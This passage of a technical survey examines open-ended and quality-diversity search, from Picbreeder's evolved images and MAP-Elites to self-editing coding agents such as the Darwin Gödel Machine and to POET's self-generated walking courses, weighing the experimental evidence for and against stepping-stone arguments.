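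Changing a single weight shows the difference. In the Picbreeder networks, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, and changing another swings the apple's stem from side to side. In the SGD copy of the skull, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they display to show both methods at their best, and they published the full set. They also tried changing the weights in random directions, in case the SGD network had an order that was hard to see one weight at a time, but this still distorted the skull.

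Their main explanation is the order of discovery. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared somewhere between generations 20 and 36, followed by a face-like image and then a skull. Later images inherited the earlier regularities, whereas SGD optimized directly toward the finished image.

But the two methods differ in several ways. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, while SGD began with a full-sized network. Picbreeder's users also chose images by taste, and human taste tends to favour symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the role of NEAT is not well understood. They suspect that the absence of an objective matters more, because the 2011 copies also came from NEAT and were still larger than the originals. However, Woolley and Stanley removed the human users when they added the objective, so their experiment can't separate the effect of having a target from the effect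 of losing human judgment.

There is much less evidence about large models. Each network in the experiment learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues treat that picture as an analogy for everything a language model knows, with each pixel standing for a question and its colour for the answer. A language model sees many examples of most regularities, and they accept that this might unify its fragmented representations. To test this, they suggest training on pictures of two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions.

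They also looked for signs of the problem in how large models behave. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three tries, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it has one general procedure for adding or more special cases that happen to cover both questions. The paper presents fractured representations in large models as a hypothesis, and it doesn't test whether more open-ended training would prevent them.

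### Targets chosen after the fact

The skull became a target because Picbreeder's users had already found it. This is the main weakness of the 2011 experiment as a comparison between planned and unplanned search.

The users who bred the skull could have ended up with any of a huge number of other interesting pictures, and Woolley and Stanley would then have had a different target. But the automated runs had to reach that one picture. A fair comparison would require choosing the target before either search began, and Picbreeder would probably do badly on such a test. Woolley and Stanley report that users who arrive with a specific picture in mind often find the site frustrating, and that re-evolving the skull from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a person.

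A similar test could be biased against Picbreeder users instead. If a researcher chose an odd picture from one of the automated runs and asked users to arrive at it by following their interests, they would almost certainly fail. Their failure would not show that following one's interests is a bad way to find pictures.

Researchers often test an algorithm on a fixed benchmark and conclude from a failure that it can't do the task. The experiment shows that this inference can be wrong. For this narrower purpose, choosing targets that Picbreeder had already reached was the right design, because it guarantees that the algorithm can produce them even when a run fails.

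A critic could also complain that NEAT found the skull only once and has shown no tendency to find it again. Woolley and Stanley partly concede the point, but answer that the real result is that Picbreeder keeps producing interesting images. They add that the same organism has never evolved twice in different lineages either. Their answer is a reasonable way to judge an open-ended search, but it changes the measure of success from reaching a given goal to finding worthwhile things. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, which Woolley and Stanley wrote the following year, calls the interpretation of the skull result controversial.

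### Planned successes and forgotten failures

Some ambitious plans have worked. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. At the time, the United States had sent only one astronaut into space, on a flight of about 15 minutes. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

In Project Gemini, NASA crews practised docking two spacecraft in Earth orbit because the Moon landing plan depended on it. This practice brought them no closer to the Moon, so a fitness score based on distance from the Moon would not have rewarded it. People can reason backwards from a goal to a step that doesn't resemble it, which the evolutionary algorithms in these experiments cannot do. The fourth premise applies to following a score, which planners don't have to do.

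The Wright brothers, another example in the book, set out to build a flying machine and succeeded. Stanley and Lehman point out that engines already existed. The example supports their view that people develop the ingredients for other reasons, but it also shows that people can succeed by pursuing a famous objective once the ingredients exist.

Stanley and Lehman could say that flight in 1903 and the Moon in 1961 were only one stepping stone away, but they would need a way to measure that distance beforehand. If every planned success can be called a short step afterwards, no evidence could count against their theory. One option would be to ask specialists to list the problems they must solve to reach the goal, and later check how many of the problems that mattered were on the list. The list would probably have been fairly good for the Moon landing, but it would have been hopeless for a computer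 in 1800.

Searches without an objective also fail, and most of these failures leave no record. Secretan and colleagues' statistics exclude every series that a user abandoned, such as those whose outcome the user disliked. The site had more than 85,000 visits in three years but just over 500 registered users, and most visitors only looked. Nobody knows what share of attempts produced anything worth keeping, so there is no success rate to compare with Woolley and Stanley's 22%.

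History has the same gap, since people remember the vacuum tube because it led to computers and forget the curiosities that led nowhere. In one of the book's own examples, Nintendo tried running taxis, short-stay hotels and an instant rice business before it made video games, and it nearly went bankrupt. A company that did the same and went bankrupt would be unlikely to appear in a book about great achievements.

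### What remains of the claim

The best-supported part of the argument is the claim in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps in choosing where to search next. The hard maze and most of the re-evolved images fit this claim, at least for evolutionary algorithms. The Apollo program doesn't contradict it, because NASA's planners could work out the intermediate steps without such a measure.

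A goal seems to be "ambitious" in the relevant sense when nobody can recognise the intermediate steps as progress before knowing where they lead. The number of steps is not enough to define it, since the Warp image took five generations on Picbreeder and has a smaller network than the eye, yet all 20 attempts to re-evolve it failed. For such goals, scoring work by its resemblance to the goal is likely to discard useful steps, and there is a good case for keeping work that looks interesting but has no obvious use. The argument gives little reason to avoid an objective when people can recognise progress along the way, as in a moonshot with a well-understood list of problems.

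Woolley and Stanley's later work fits this more limited claim. In their 2012 paper they write that their concerns do not imply that objectives are never useful. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, let a person guiding a search through the maze problems switch between breeding from chosen robots, running a short novelty search from them, and optimising them towards the goal. This combined approach found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone, and also faster than a person breeding robots unaided. The screen showed each robot's path through the maze, so the person could presumably see which robots were heading into dead ends.

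## Archives of varied solutions, from MAP-Elites to self-editing agents

A search that keeps only its highest scorer throws away stepping stones, while novelty search can go on producing behaviours that nobody wants. Quality diversity is meant to avoid both problems by searching for many kinds of solution and keeping the best of each kind in an archive. Any solution in the archive can become the starting point for the next attempt.

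### How MAP-Elites works

The most popular quality diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user supplies a performance score and a few features that describe candidate solutions. For a robot, the score might be its speed, and the features might be its weight and leg length. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid, and each cell holds an elite, the fastest robot found so far whose weight and leg length fall in that cell's ranges.

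The program first creates some random candidates and puts each one in its cell. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite with a random change.
2. Test the copy to find out its score and its features, which determine the cell it belongs in.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the current elite, which the program then deletes. Otherwise, discard the copy.

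Robots compete only with others in the same cell, and the slowest elite on the grid is as likely to become a parent as the fastest.

Here is a small grid with invented speeds.

| | Short legs | Medium legs | Long legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Medium weight | 5 | 7 | – |
| Heavy | 3 | 4 | – |

Suppose the next three copies turn out as follows.

| Parent | Copy belongs in | Copy's speed | Current elite | Outcome |
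|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium weight, medium legs (7) | Medium weight, medium legs | 6 | 7 | Discarded |
| Medium weight, medium legs (7) | Medium weight, long legs | 2 | None | Stored |
| Medium weight, long legs (2) | Light, long legs | 9 | 3 | Replaces the elite |

The second copy inherits a good gait from the fastest robot, but it keeps falling over because its body is too heavy for its long legs. It is the slowest robot on the grid, and MAP-Elites stores it only because its cell was empty. The third copy has a lighter body, so it stays upright and becomes the fastest robot.

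A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded the second copy. Suppose one copy in 100 grows longer legs and one in 100 gets a lighter body. The search that kept only the fastest robot would need both changes in the same copy, which takes about 10,000 copies on average. MAP-Elites would need about 1,500, even though it picks the right parent only once in seven or eight tries. But if the long-legged robot had been faster than its parent, the search that kept only the fastest robot would have needed 200 copies. A search with an archive makes most of its copies from parents that lead to no improvement, and these extra copies are worthwhile only when the score is deceptive.

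### Evidence from the first experiments

Mouret and Clune tried MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to judge whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The features were total connection cost and modularity, meaning how cleanly a network divides into separate parts. They ran each method 20 times. The best network from MAP-Elites was significantly more accurate than the best from an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, even though the ordinary algorithm selected only for accuracy. MAP-Elites also beat random sampling and an earlier quality diversity method.

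Mouret and Clune then traced where the elites had come from. No elite in their sample had a parent more than halfway across the grid, so single steps were fairly local. But the full lineages of four randomly chosen elites often passed through many different regions. This fits the stepping-stone account, though four lineages are very few, and a winding route doesn't prove that a direct one was unavailable. They also called their data preliminary and planned to redo every experiment.

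Nguyen and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2015, which Mouret and Clune cite. They compared MAP-Elites with a separate search for each cell, and MAP-Elites found better solutions for the individual cells. Sharing an archive therefore helped even when the aim was to fill one particular cell.

Similar genomes may explain why a solution of one kind makes a good starting point for another. Mouret (2020), in *Evolving the Behavior of Machines*, reports that solutions that behave very differently often have similar genomes, much as people and fruit flies share about 60% of their genes. A small change to one good solution, or a combination of two, is therefore fairly likely to give another good one.

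Archives are also useful when the problem changes. Mouret describes a six-legged robot for which researchers had used MAP-Elites to collect about 15,000 gaits in simulation, each relying on the legs to a different extent. After damage such as a broken leg, the robot tried gaits from this collection and usually found a working one within two minutes. Many of those gaits would have been useless to an undamaged robot, and a search for the single fastest gait would not have kept them.

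### A second attempt at the Picbreeder images

Woolley and Stanley had tried to re-evolve Picbreeder images by selecting for resemblance to them, and had mostly failed. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tried the same task with MAP-Elites. They expected an archive to supply better stepping stones because pictures in it would compete only with others of the same kind.

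The search still scored candidates by how closely they matched a target image. According to Mouret's slides, *Quality diversity*, the grid's two features were the complexity of the genome and of the image. A simple network that drew a simple shape therefore competed only with others like it, and could survive even if more elaborate pictures looked more like the skull. Gaier and colleagues report that quality diversity "far outperforms" objective-based search at matching the images.

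Keeping varied candidates helped, as Stanley and Lehman would expect, but the result also weakens part of their argument. Woolley and Stanley had blamed the objective for their failures, yet Gaier and colleagues did much better while still using it. At least part of the trouble seems to have come from keeping only the highest-scoring candidates.

The comparison does not show whether a grid is the best way to keep variety. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most studies of this kind, including Gaier's, compare quality diversity with a search for a single objective. Very few compare it with methods that pursue several objectives at once or look for several peaks, which also keep a range of candidates. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists many successes,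 including virtual creatures, soft robots and games with misleading rewards, in which quality diversity found a better best solution than traditional searches did. The same caution applies to these results, because those traditional searches also looked for a single best solution.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore used an archive to play video games. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2021 as *First return, then explore*. Their best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game in which the player must cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring any points. A program that learns from points and starts by pressing buttons at random therefore has almost nothing to learn from.

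Go-Explore treats each distinct situation in the game as a cell and stores the best route it has found to that situation. It then works in a loop:

1. Choose a cell, favouring those it has seen less often.
2. Return to that situation, for example by reloading a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there and add any new situations, or better routes to old ones, to the archive.

One version of the rule for choosing cells gives a cell seen C times a weight of 1/√(C + 1), so a cell seen seven times is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one seen 500 times. After exploration, a separate phase uses the best recorded routes to train a neural network that can cope with some randomness in the game.

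Go-Explore makes no random moves until it has finished the return step, because exploring along the way makes distant places hard to reach. If a promising room is 100 moves from the start and a program makes a random move 5% of the time, it gets through all 100 without a random move in only about one attempt in 170.

Without any features designed for this game, Go-Explore averaged more than 40,000 points, about four times the best earlier result for a learning program. The game's score was still the measure of success, but the archive kept the search going through long stretches when that score didn't change.

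Reloading a saved state is easy in a simulator and usually impossible in the physical world. Software development allows something similar, since programmers routinely store every version of their code and can return to any of them. An archive therefore suits a search through programs rather well.

### Language models as the source of variation

The methods above make random changes, and nearly all random changes to a computer program break it. More recently, researchers have had language models write the changes instead. The model reads one or more stored programs and writes a new version, which is much more likely to be worth testing than a randomly changed one.

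FunSearch, an early success published by Google DeepMind in December 2023, searches for short programs that score well on a mathematical problem. It runs each program to score it and stores programs in several separate populations called islands. To generate a new program, it picks two from one island, favoring high scores and short code, and prompts a language model to write a better one. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts them with copies of good programs from the rest. In one problem, the goal is to pick as many points as possible from a grid with three values in each dimension without any three lying on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

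AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended this approach from short functions to whole files of code. Its archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. From the archive, it selects a program for the language model to change and other programs to show the model as inspiration. The user has to supply code that scores every candidate. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than with Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

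*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI agents that edit their own code. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools and instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the surrounding program. It starts from one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a stored agent, which reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.

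The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however badly it scores. Any agent in the archive can be picked as a parent, with a probability roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of this rule weights each agent by its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children then gets a weight of 0.05, while one that solves a quarter and has none gets 0.25 and is five times as likely to be picked.

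The score is the share of tasks solved on a coding benchmark. It rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where an agent has to change existing software as instructed, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Since the language model stayed the same, the gains came from the surrounding program, which acquired better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs.

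Unlike a MAP-Elites grid, this archive has no features or cells, so its rules include no check on whether two agents differ in kind. Any variety comes from separate branches diverging.

### Successors in 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program that both performs the task and makes the changes, so it can rewrite its own way of improving. The archive and the choice of parents work much as before. On Polyglot, the gains were comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots, and these gains held up on tasks the search had not used. Some hyperagents added a lasting memory and a record of past performance to their own code.

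The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses parents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, explain that an agent's own success rate is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores a potential parent by pooling the results of the agent and all its descendants:

successes in the whole family ÷ (successes + failures in the whole family)

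Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 9 and 7. The family's rate is 28 out of 60, or 47%. Agent B solves only 9 of 20, but its children solve 13 and 14, so its family's rate is 36 out of 60, or 60%. The search will tend to build on B, although A is the better coder. This formula expresses the idea of a stepping stone, but it can identify B as one only after some of B's descendants have done well. Until an agent has children, the search can use only that agent's own results.

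Iacob and colleagues combined this selection rule with hyperagents and ran the search on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During the search, the coding agents ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before it answers. The percentages below are for tasks that were not used in the search.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
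| GPT-6 Astra in a standard agent | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Best agent from the archive search | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |

The search gained about six points at the effort setting it had used. At medium effort the gain was under two points, and at high effort the standard agent scored slightly higher. On this benchmark, letting the model think for longer helped more than the search did. The search may have mostly found ways to make up for a lack of thinking.

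### What happens without the archive

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much that part contributed. For these systems, the obvious ablation is to drop the archive and always build on the latest version.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive, and the full system significantly outperformed that version. In their later hyperagent experiments, they report "little to no progress" without open-ended exploration, though removing self-improvement had a similar effect. *MemPro* (2026), a system that evolves memory programs for AI agents, keeps a branching tree of versions. When its developers made it work from only the latest version, performance on questions about long conversations clearly dropped. Performance also dropped when they removed any of three other parts, such as the ability to edit code as well as prompts.

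These results are consistent, but editing only the latest version is a weak baseline. If one change damages the program, every later version inherits the damage, because the search never goes back. An archive fixes this even if the search never uses a weak solution as a stepping stone. A comparison with a search that always edits the best version so far would separate the two benefits, because that search can undo a bad change but still discards promising candidates with low scores.

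Karpathy's autoresearch runs a coding agent for hours or days. Roughly, it commits changes that improve the score and reverts those that make it worse. In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) argue that this amounts to greedy local search. In their system, a coordinating agent starts each new search agent on a separate branch of the code. The branch can continue from any earlier agent's work or start from the original program.

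In one test, the systems tried to speed up a language model's output. Autoresearch reached 1.80 times the original speed after about 12 hours, and SwarmResearch reached 4.58 times in about 11 hours. CORAL, in which several agents share a memory, reached 2.26 times. All three used the same underlying model. Across 15 optimisation tasks, SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten and tied on two, and it beat EvoX, an evolutionary method, on 13 and tied on one. But each system had only one run per task, and some of the differences on mathematical tasks were small.

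Apart from its archive, SwarmResearch also differed in starting many of its agents with a blank conversation history, which makes them less likely to stick with earlier approaches. Virk and colleagues therefore ran a stripped-down version in which the coordinator could only choose which branch each new agent started from. They compared it with fixed numbers of agents that worked in parallel and could read a shared history of all the agents' code. Averaged over three runs, the coordinated version beat the best fixed arrangement on four of five tasks. The coordinator ran on a different model from the agents but could not pass them ideas, so the advantage probably came from choosing better starting branches.

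Both sides of that comparison could return to old versions, so an archive seems to help only if something makes the search use it. Virk and colleagues describe the same problem in systems like CORAL, where all the agents abandon their own directions to improve the strongest solution once they can see it. MAP-Elites avoids this by picking cells at random, and the Darwin Gödel Machine discourages it by making agents that already have many children less likely to be selected again.

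*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some evidence of how archived programs help, by testing an open-source system on the problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled. Some configurations that used only other stored programs as inspiration beat AlphaEvolve's result, while those that relied only on a program's own line of ancestors did not. Using MAP-Elites was another key factor in beating it. These comparisons, which rest on three runs each, suggest that an archive helps partly by letting the language model combine ideas from different lines, a separate benefit from preserving a single weak ancestor.

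### How many stepping stones the tasks need

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) presents the main evidence against elaborate archives. It compares popular code-evolution systems with two simple baselines on mathematical bounds, agent design, optimisation problems and machine learning competitions. The baselines matched or outperformed the systems in all four areas. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that further progress depends more on the setup around the search than on the search method.

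This doesn't contradict the ablations outright. Removing an archive can badly damage a system designed around one, even if a simpler system would have done just as well. Gideoni and colleagues show that the archive may not matter much to the result, although the particular systems in the ablations depend on it.

One explanation is that the tasks need few stepping stones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs of four code-evolution frameworks on 16 tasks. The chain of parents from the original program to the final best one had a median length of four on a set of programming-contest problems, and was only somewhat longer on mathematical problems. Chains this short leave little room for a long detour through unpromising programs. A disproportionate share of the edits that led to new best scores were also routine, such as tuning settings, making code more efficient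 and bringing in outside libraries. An archive adds little if a language model can improve the best program directly, for the same reason that MAP-Elites loses to a simpler search when longer legs make the robot faster straight away.

Noisy scores are another problem. Gideoni and colleagues found that automated searches for agent designs picked designs that performed worse than a simple majority vote, because scores varied widely from one test to the next. For example, if 80 equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will score about 65% on average. The search then prefers that agent although it is no better than the others. A larger archive tends to make the luckiest score even higher.

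The score can also consistently reward the wrong thing. The contest problems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* have a public score, used during the search, and a private score, used for the final judgment. The best public score so far did not reliably predict the private score.

### Varied search towards a fixed goal

All of these systems optimise a fixed score. Their results help show whether varied search is a good way to reach a goal, but they provide no direct evidence about search without a goal.

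This difference affects what the systems can discover. When Stanley was breeding an alien face on Picbreeder and noticed that it looked like a car, he changed his goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine might produce an agent that does poorly on the benchmark but is very good at explaining code to beginners. The archive would keep it as a weak coder, but the system would not detect its skill at explaining. Its descendants would stand out only if they solved more benchmark tasks.

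A fixed score can also stop guiding the search. In the DeepSWE experiment, the archive search with a fixed evaluator stopped improving before the run ended, while a version that also evolved a code reviewer kept improving and reached 82.1% at low effort. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hyperagents worked on finite benchmarks with fixed evaluation, and that the results do not establish unlimited improvement. Their main experiments also used a fixed rule for choosing parents.

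MAP-Elites is also limited because a person has to choose the features of the grid. Mouret gives the example of a grid based on a robot's path across the ground. If a robot learned to fly, the program would record only its path projected onto the floor and would file it with walking robots that had taken the same route. The archive would have a separate place for flight only if the experimenter had already thought of it.

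## Systems that invent their own problems

MAP-Elites and its successors keep many kinds of solution, but a person has to set the problem. In nature, problems evolve along with solutions. Trees grew taller, which put their leaves out of reach, and giraffes evolved necks long enough to reach them. Some programs imitate this by inventing new problems while they learn to solve the old ones. How long they can keep going depends on which problems they can represent and how they select the ones worth solving.

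### How POET works

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let a program design obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. An agent solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

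POET starts with one flat course and one agent with random weights. It then works through four steps over and over:

1. **Mutate courses.** The program copies courses whose agents score at least 200 and randomly changes the stumps, gaps, stairs or roughness of the ground.
2. **Admit some of the copies.** It tests an agent on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
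3. **Optimise the agents.** Every agent practises on its own course.
4. **Attempt transfers.** The program tries each agent on the other courses. If a visiting agent outscores the course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The admission rule tests only whether an agent seems likely to learn something on a course soon, not how valuable the course is. The upper score limit is above the success mark of 230, so a course that an agent can already finish may still be admitted if the agent has room to improve. An older method, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a new maze only if an existing agent could solve it. Wang and colleagues point out that this discards problems an agent could have mastered with a little practice.

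Each round of mutation produces up to 512 candidate courses, far more than POET can admit. POET gives priority to novel courses, scoring novelty as novelty search does but using the numbers that describe a course instead of behaviour. (However, Wang and colleagues write in their account of the experiments that the lowest-scoring candidates enter first.) The program tries all the current agents on a candidate, gives it a copy of the best one, and checks the limits again in case the course is too easy for that agent. In the main experiments, up to 20 courses could be active at once, and new ones replaced the oldest.

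For the practice step, POET uses evolution strategies, a method that tests many slightly altered copies of a network and moves its weights towards the copies that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ]

Here θ is the network's weights, εᵢ is the random change in the i-th copy, σ sets the size of the changes, E is the score on the course, and α sets the length of the step. Wang and colleagues used 512 copies per step. Each step is ordinary optimisation towards a score, so POET still has objectives, but it has many small ones and keeps replacing them.

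### A walker that learned to stand up

The clearest stepping stone in the experiments began on the flat course, where the agent had learned to move on its knees, which works well enough on flat ground. At iteration 400, POET created a new course from the flat one by adding small stumps. The agent on the new course started with the kneeling gait and often stumbled, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one.

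With further practice on the flat course, the standing agent reached a score of 349. Wang and colleagues also let the kneeling agent practise alone for 3,000 iterations, and it reached only 309 without substantively changing its gait. Both scores are far above the success mark, so the transfer improved a solution that POET had already found. But the agent had learned something on a harder course that helped it on an easier one, and training arranged from easy to hard would have missed this.

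In each of three runs, POET held about 19,000 rounds of tests to see whether an agent from another course should replace a course's current agent, and about half of these rounds ended in a replacement. Some replacements were probably flukes, since scores vary between attempts and a new agent needed only one good score. In a 2020 follow-up, Wang and colleagues required the new agent to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both immediately and after one step of training. POET then produced equally varied and difficult courses with about 20% less computation.

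Switching transfers off gives stronger evidence that they matter. Wang and colleagues graded courses by how many of three conditions they met, which were stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. In the standard "hardcore" version of this walking task, the corresponding values are 2, 3 and 1. All three ordinary runs of POET solved a course that met all three conditions, but none of the three runs without transfers did.

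### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new agents on them directly with the same optimisation method. They made five attempts at each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on high stumps, while POET scored more than 230 on each. The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. The score is deceptive, as it was in the maze experiments, because an agent that tries to jump will at first score worse than one that stops.

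Direct training is a weak baseline, because teachers normally start with something easy. Wang and colleagues therefore built a curriculum for each of a sample of POET's courses. Each curriculum began on flat ground and raised the obstacles slightly towards those of the target course whenever the agent scored 200. The curricula often succeeded on courses that met one of the three conditions but fell clearly short on those that met two or three.

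The curriculum had as many practice steps as POET had used along the chain of courses and transfers that led to the solution. This count leaves out POET's practice on side branches that didn't contribute to that solution, although those branches produced solved courses of their own. As with the Picbreeder images, the open-ended search had also already reached the targets, and Wang and colleagues accept that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance.

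Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with a more gradual curriculum, which raised the whole landscape from flat to full height in steps of 2%, and with a second learning algorithm, PPO. These controls solved courses from early in POET's runs but failed on the late ones. The result therefore doesn't depend on one learning algorithm or on one crude way of increasing the difficulty.

Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) obtained a more mixed result in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, where they let the lengths and widths of the walker's legs evolve along with its network. Such searches often settle on one body too early, because a network adapted to one pair of legs does badly with any other. POET kept a wider variety of bodies than either a flat course that never changed or a handmade curriculum that switched every five generations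 between flat ground, pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs.

However, the handmade curriculum did best on the most difficult unfamiliar courses. POET's walkers did better on flat ground and on courses close to those they had trained on. Stensby and colleagues think that rapid switching between courses forced a cautious gait that worked almost everywhere. They also note that they lacked the computing time for POET to reach very difficult courses. Each of their runs evaluated 384,000 walkers, while a full run by Wang and colleagues, with 20 courses, 512 copies per step and 25,200 steps, comes to roughly 250 million tests. The Oslo result therefore doesn't show how a longer run would compare, but it suggests that inventing problems and solving them one by one does not necessarily produce agents that can handle unfamiliar ones.

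### Why the first version ran out

In the first POET, stump height changed in steps of 0.2 up to a maximum of 5, and gap width in steps of 0.4 up to 10, so each had about 25 levels. The walker's body was fixed, which limited how far it could jump. Once agents could handle most of the feasible combinations, few useful courses remained.

*Enhanced POET* replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and gives the height of the ground there. Picbreeder uses the same kind of network to draw its pictures. The ground is usually flat or sloping at first and becomes more intricate as the network grows. In principle, a large enough network can describe any landscape at any level of detail.

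There is no obvious way to compare two such landscapes, because two networks with quite different weights may draw nearly the same hill. Wang and colleagues therefore judged a course by how agents rank on it. The program tests all current and archived agents on the course, clips extremely high and low scores, and replaces the scores with ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

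Here is an example with invented scores.

| Course | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 260 | 210 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Slightly rough ground | 240 | 200 | 150 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60 | 90 | 180 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The rough course is harder for every agent, but its distance from the flat course is zero because it puts the agents in the same order. The course with stumps reverses the order, which gives a distance of √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. By this measure, a course is new if it calls for a different skill, regardless of how it looks. The measure isn't specific to walking, so it could apply to any set of problems and agents. On the original obstacle courses, it produced the same variety and difficulty as the old measure but needed about 82% more computation.

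Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether such a system is still inventing anything. Their metric, ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), counts a course if it meets two conditions. When the course appears, it must be neither too hard nor too easy for the agents the run has produced so far, including archived ones, which excludes problems that old agents can already handle. Some agent must also eventually solve it, which excludes impossible courses.

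| | Original POET | Enhanced POET |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a course | A few numbers for each type of obstacle | A network that can grow |
| Novelty of a course | Different numbers from earlier courses | Different ranking of agents |
| ANNECS over a long run | Levels off after about 20,000 iterations | Rises almost in a straight line, slightly more slowly after 30,000 |

Each curve summarises five runs, and the experiments normally lasted 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two systems differ in several ways, so the curves alone don't show which change kept the enhanced version from plateauing. Wang and colleagues attribute the original system's plateau to its finite description of the courses. This is plausible because the new novelty measure did not produce more varied or harder courses when they tested it with the old description.

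The original curve looks like that of a field approaching a ceiling, and the ceiling came from the way people had described the problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the slight slowdown in the enhanced version to something else: later courses are harder, so agents need more practice before their courses can produce offspring. Discovery can therefore slow down even when plenty remains to discover.

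But they expect the enhanced system to stop eventually too. Its network can describe endless landscapes, but a two-legged walker can cross only some of them, and at some point no physically possible course would still be a new challenge. They attribute this limit to the world of obstacle courses and consider the algorithm unlimited. They tested it only on walkers, so the idea that it would keep going in a richer world is a hypothesis.

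### A language model as judge of interest

A richer world also contains far more problems that are not worth solving. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a program that looks only for progress could keep learning new arrangements forever.

Researchers had often tried to write formulas for what makes a problem interesting. Zhang and colleagues argued that such formulas fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They proposed asking a language model which problems are interesting, because it has learned from a huge amount of text in which people write about what they find interesting or boring.

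OMNI combines this judgment with learning progress. For each task, the program keeps a recent success rate and a slower-moving average, adjusts both so that changes at low success rates count for more, and takes the difference. If the agent always fails or always completes a task, the difference is zero and the agent rarely practices it. OMNI then tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which others people would find interesting. If the model classifies a task as boring, OMNI multiplies the chance of choosing that task by 0.001.

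OMNI heavily penalizes boring tasks. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed equal progress, 14% of practice would go to the interesting ones under learning progress alone, compared with more than 99% under OMNI.

Zhang and colleagues tested those numbers of tasks in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The interesting tasks came from the game itself, such as collecting wood or making a tool. The boring ones were repetitions of these, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were designed to be impossible. The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

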